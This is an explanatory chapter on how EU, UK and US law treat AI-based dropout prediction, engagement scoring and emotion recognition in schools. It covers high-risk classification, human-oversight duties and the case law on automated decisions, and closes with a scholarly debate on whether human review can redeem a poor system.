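Short of a ban, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain its four entries for education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
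- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The Act's definition of AI covers machine-learning models fitted to past students' records. A rule such as "flag anyone with ten absences" is probably outside the Act, because the definition is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

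Annex III doesn't mention dropout or disengagement. The closest entry is the evaluation of learning outcomes, and lawyers could read it in two ways.

On the wide reading, a dropout score is high-risk because it often uses grades and staff use it to decide what support a student gets. The entry explicitly includes outcomes that institutions use to "steer the learning process". The draft guidelines give this reading some support because they list finding gaps in a student's knowledge and recommending remedial modules as purposes of an evaluation.

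On the narrow reading, evaluating a learning outcome means comparing what a student knows or can do with a standard, whereas a dropout score predicts whether the student will leave. The draft mostly supports this reading. It limits the entry to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a formal unit of teaching. It also excludes learning analytics platforms that track engagement and progress and give teachers insights. That description nearly fits the Open University's dashboard.

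The narrow reading is therefore more likely to prevail when a flag only prompts a conversation. But the European Commission excludes these platforms because they generally don't make final decisions about a student's path, and that reason no longer applies once a school uses the output to make such a decision. The table applies the draft to several uses of a model's output.

| What the school does | Probable status under the education entries |
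|---|---|
| A tutor gets a dropout flag and talks to the student | Not high-risk |
| A teacher uses an engagement score to help set final grades | High-risk (learning outcomes) |
| Staff consider a recommended move to a lower-level class | High-risk (level of education) |
| Staff consider a recommended special-education placement | High-risk (level of education) |
| Staff get an alert about possible bullying in a corridor | Not high-risk |

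The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final guidelines will not be legally binding, although national authorities will very probably follow them.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take it out of that category. Systems listed in Annex III can be exempt if they only do minor or preparatory tasks, but Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* quotes the rule that a system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as nearly every dropout model does. The rule applies only to systems that Annex III already covers, so it doesn't make every dropout model high-risk.

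A school can also change a system's legal status by misusing it. For example, a school that buys a product for counselling but uses the scores to assign students to lower-level classes may take on the developer's legal duties as well as its own.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables reviewers to

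- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- intervene or stop the system

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. The article also doesn't require a reviewer to gather evidence. A dashboard with a warning about over-reliance, an explanation of the score and an "ignore" button might largely satisfy it, even if the tutor never spoke to a student.

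Article 14(5) is stricter and requires at least two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it. It applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so a school does not need a second person to confirm a student flag.

Under Article 26, a school that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time to investigate, although a court could well treat it as part of "support". The school must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend it if a serious risk appears. If the system helps to make decisions about students, the school must tell them. Under such a rule, the two students at Cudahy High School would not have had to learn about their dropout scores from a reporter.

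Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The Act does not specify which measure of accuracy to use, so a developer could report only an AUC. A school should therefore ask for precision at the threshold it plans to use.

### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires a public school or university to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers how and how often the school will use the system, whom it may harm, how human oversight will work, and how people can complain. Private institutions that provide public services have the same duty. Amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allow an institution to refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of writing everything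 again. The school still has to describe its oversight, but it does not have to show that reviewers catch errors.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a person was involved. A student moved to a lower class could ask what part the score played and what else the school considered. A teacher who wrote down what she checked could answer easily. The article wouldn't help a student who was only flagged for a phone call, because the system would probably not be high-risk and a call does not affect the student significantly.

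### The dates now in force

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites reasons including delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Developers who follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

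Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. A private university could therefore keep using an unchanged system indefinitely without complying. It is debatable whether refitting a model every year, as Nevada's supplier does, would count as a significant change.

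The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so a student would probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

Whether or not a system is high-risk, schools have had a duty since February 2025 to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The original law required schools to do their best to ensure a sufficient level. The amended law requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy, and according to the Future of Life Institute's text, they need not guarantee any particular level. This is a weak safeguard, because a tutor could still review flags without having been shown what a false alarm rate means.

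The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. In exceptional cases, developers and schools may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to check a system for discrimination where this is strictly necessary. A university could check whether its flags are equally reliable for disabled students, but it has no obligation to do so for systems outside the high-risk category.

### The ban on inferring emotions

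The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban covers webcam detectors that infer students' emotions, even if a teacher carefully checks every alert. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. Alerts based only on answers and hint requests, like those in the Lumilo trial, should therefore fall outside the ban.

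It is less obvious whether attention is an emotion. The Act's introductory text gives happiness, anger and embarrassment as examples of emotions and treats pain and tiredness as physical states, but it doesn't mention attention or engagement. The 2025 guidelines do, and their examples of banned uses include a school using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. They allow software that tracks where an exam candidate is looking, provided it infers no emotion.

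This ban probably allows a camera that counts raised hands, but it prohibits one that labels students bored. A single "engagement" score calculated from posture and gaze is a less clear case. A developer could argue that the score describes behaviour, but a school would be unwise to rely on that argument if the product is sold as a way to see who is interested.

The exceptions are narrow. According to the guidelines, the medical exception covers uses such as approved therapeutic devices, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing, so a university could not easily use it to justify scanning students' webcam video for signs of unhappiness. A system that qualifies for an exception may still be high-risk.

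### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any student data, including scores that are not high-risk under the AI Act. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. An introductory passage adds that such decisions should not concern children.

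A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for a university to argue that any human signature takes its decisions outside Article 22. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

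The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. A school that buys scores from a company with a secret formula cannot explain them either. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system actually used their data. If a company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

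Suppose a college flags 150 students for a move to a lower track, and the flags have a precision of 40%, as in the earlier example. One tutor glances at each score and moves 148 of the students. Her decisions look automated, even though she clicked the button, because she drew strongly on the flags. The move is also probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

A second tutor meets each student, reads their recent work and moves 65. The flag only determined whom she met, so she has a good claim to have made the decisions herself. If the flags had a precision of 98%, a careful tutor would also agree with nearly all of them, so her notes would be better evidence of a real review than her rate of disagreement.

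If the first tutor had only phoned all 150 students, Article 22 would almost certainly not apply, because an offer of help affects a student less seriously than a change of class does. The law therefore allows a tutor to act on a doubtful flag when the action is mild.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

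The regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which predates the Act, describes in more detail what the phrase involves. Reviewers should take an active part and not apply recommendations routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh its recommendation alongside other factors. The tutor who glanced at 150 scores would fail this test, while the one who met the students would very probably pass.

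The consequences of failing are milder than in the EU. British organisations can now generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the student about the decision and let the student comment on it, ask for a person to intervene, and contest it. Tighter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which would matter for a university that combined its engagement data with a wellbeing survey.

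In effect, Britain lets a university have a person check a decision after a student complains, rather than before making it. This saves staff time if few decisions are wrong. But a student who is discouraged by a move to a lower class, or who assumes the computer must be right, may never ask for a review.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect a child's school records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. The right to request corrections would help with a wrongly recorded absence, but not with a doubtful prediction calculated from accurate records. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination whether or not software is involved.

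The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a US federal law, is stricter about evidence than anything in the AI Act. It forbids schools to rely on a single measure when deciding whether a child has a disability or what programme would suit them. However accurate a screening is, a school must collect a second kind of evidence before using the result for either decision.

### How much checking is enough?

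European and British rules don't set a minimum review time, require a particular source of evidence or specify how often reviewers should be expected to disagree with the system. National courts have begun to fill in the details. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its staff reviewed decisions to remove drivers accused of fraud. The court found the human review little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that the reviewers had real influence or were qualified. A school in a similar dispute would need records of what its staff looked at and what they changed.

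More checking is not necessarily better. A tutor who spends ten minutes rereading the attendance figures behind a flag learns less than one who spends three minutes on the phone. Under guidelines on automated decisions that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, but none of the data has to be independent of the score.

The rules also do very little for students the system misses. A reviewer can override a flag and a student can contest a decision, but a student who was never flagged usually has no review and no decision to contest. A university could comply fully with the rules on human review without contacting any of the students its system missed.

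### Can human review make a poor system acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and can introduce their own biases.

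Green's second objection is that if review doesn't reliably catch errors, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty system because a person has the final word, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Wisconsin illustrates the danger, because the state left it to school staff to question its dropout scores but, according to principals, gave them little training.

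He would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the system was introduced. Article 27 of the AI Act covers part of the first step by requiring a written assessment before use, but it doesn't require a test of the reviewers or public approval.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone may also be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with respect. A student who is about to lose a place on a course may reasonably want to speak to somebody even if the conversation doesn't make the decision more accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and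 Price want lawmakers to state which of these roles a reviewer has, and to regulate the reviewer and the software together.

Johann Laux replies in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that oversight can be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. To limit the damage officials can do, democracies already require them to give reasons, share decisions with others and let other people review the results. A university could similarly ask tutors to record their reasons and have a colleague check a sample.

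Green's criticism is strongest when a reviewer sees only the score and the records behind it, much like the tutors in the GPT-4 experiment. It is weaker when the reviewer can also talk to the student, but the AI Act treats both kinds of review the same. A school could produce the evidence Green demands with fairly little effort. Staff would review some past cases whose outcomes the school already knows, using only the information they would have had at the time, and the school would count how many errors they corrected and how many they introduced.
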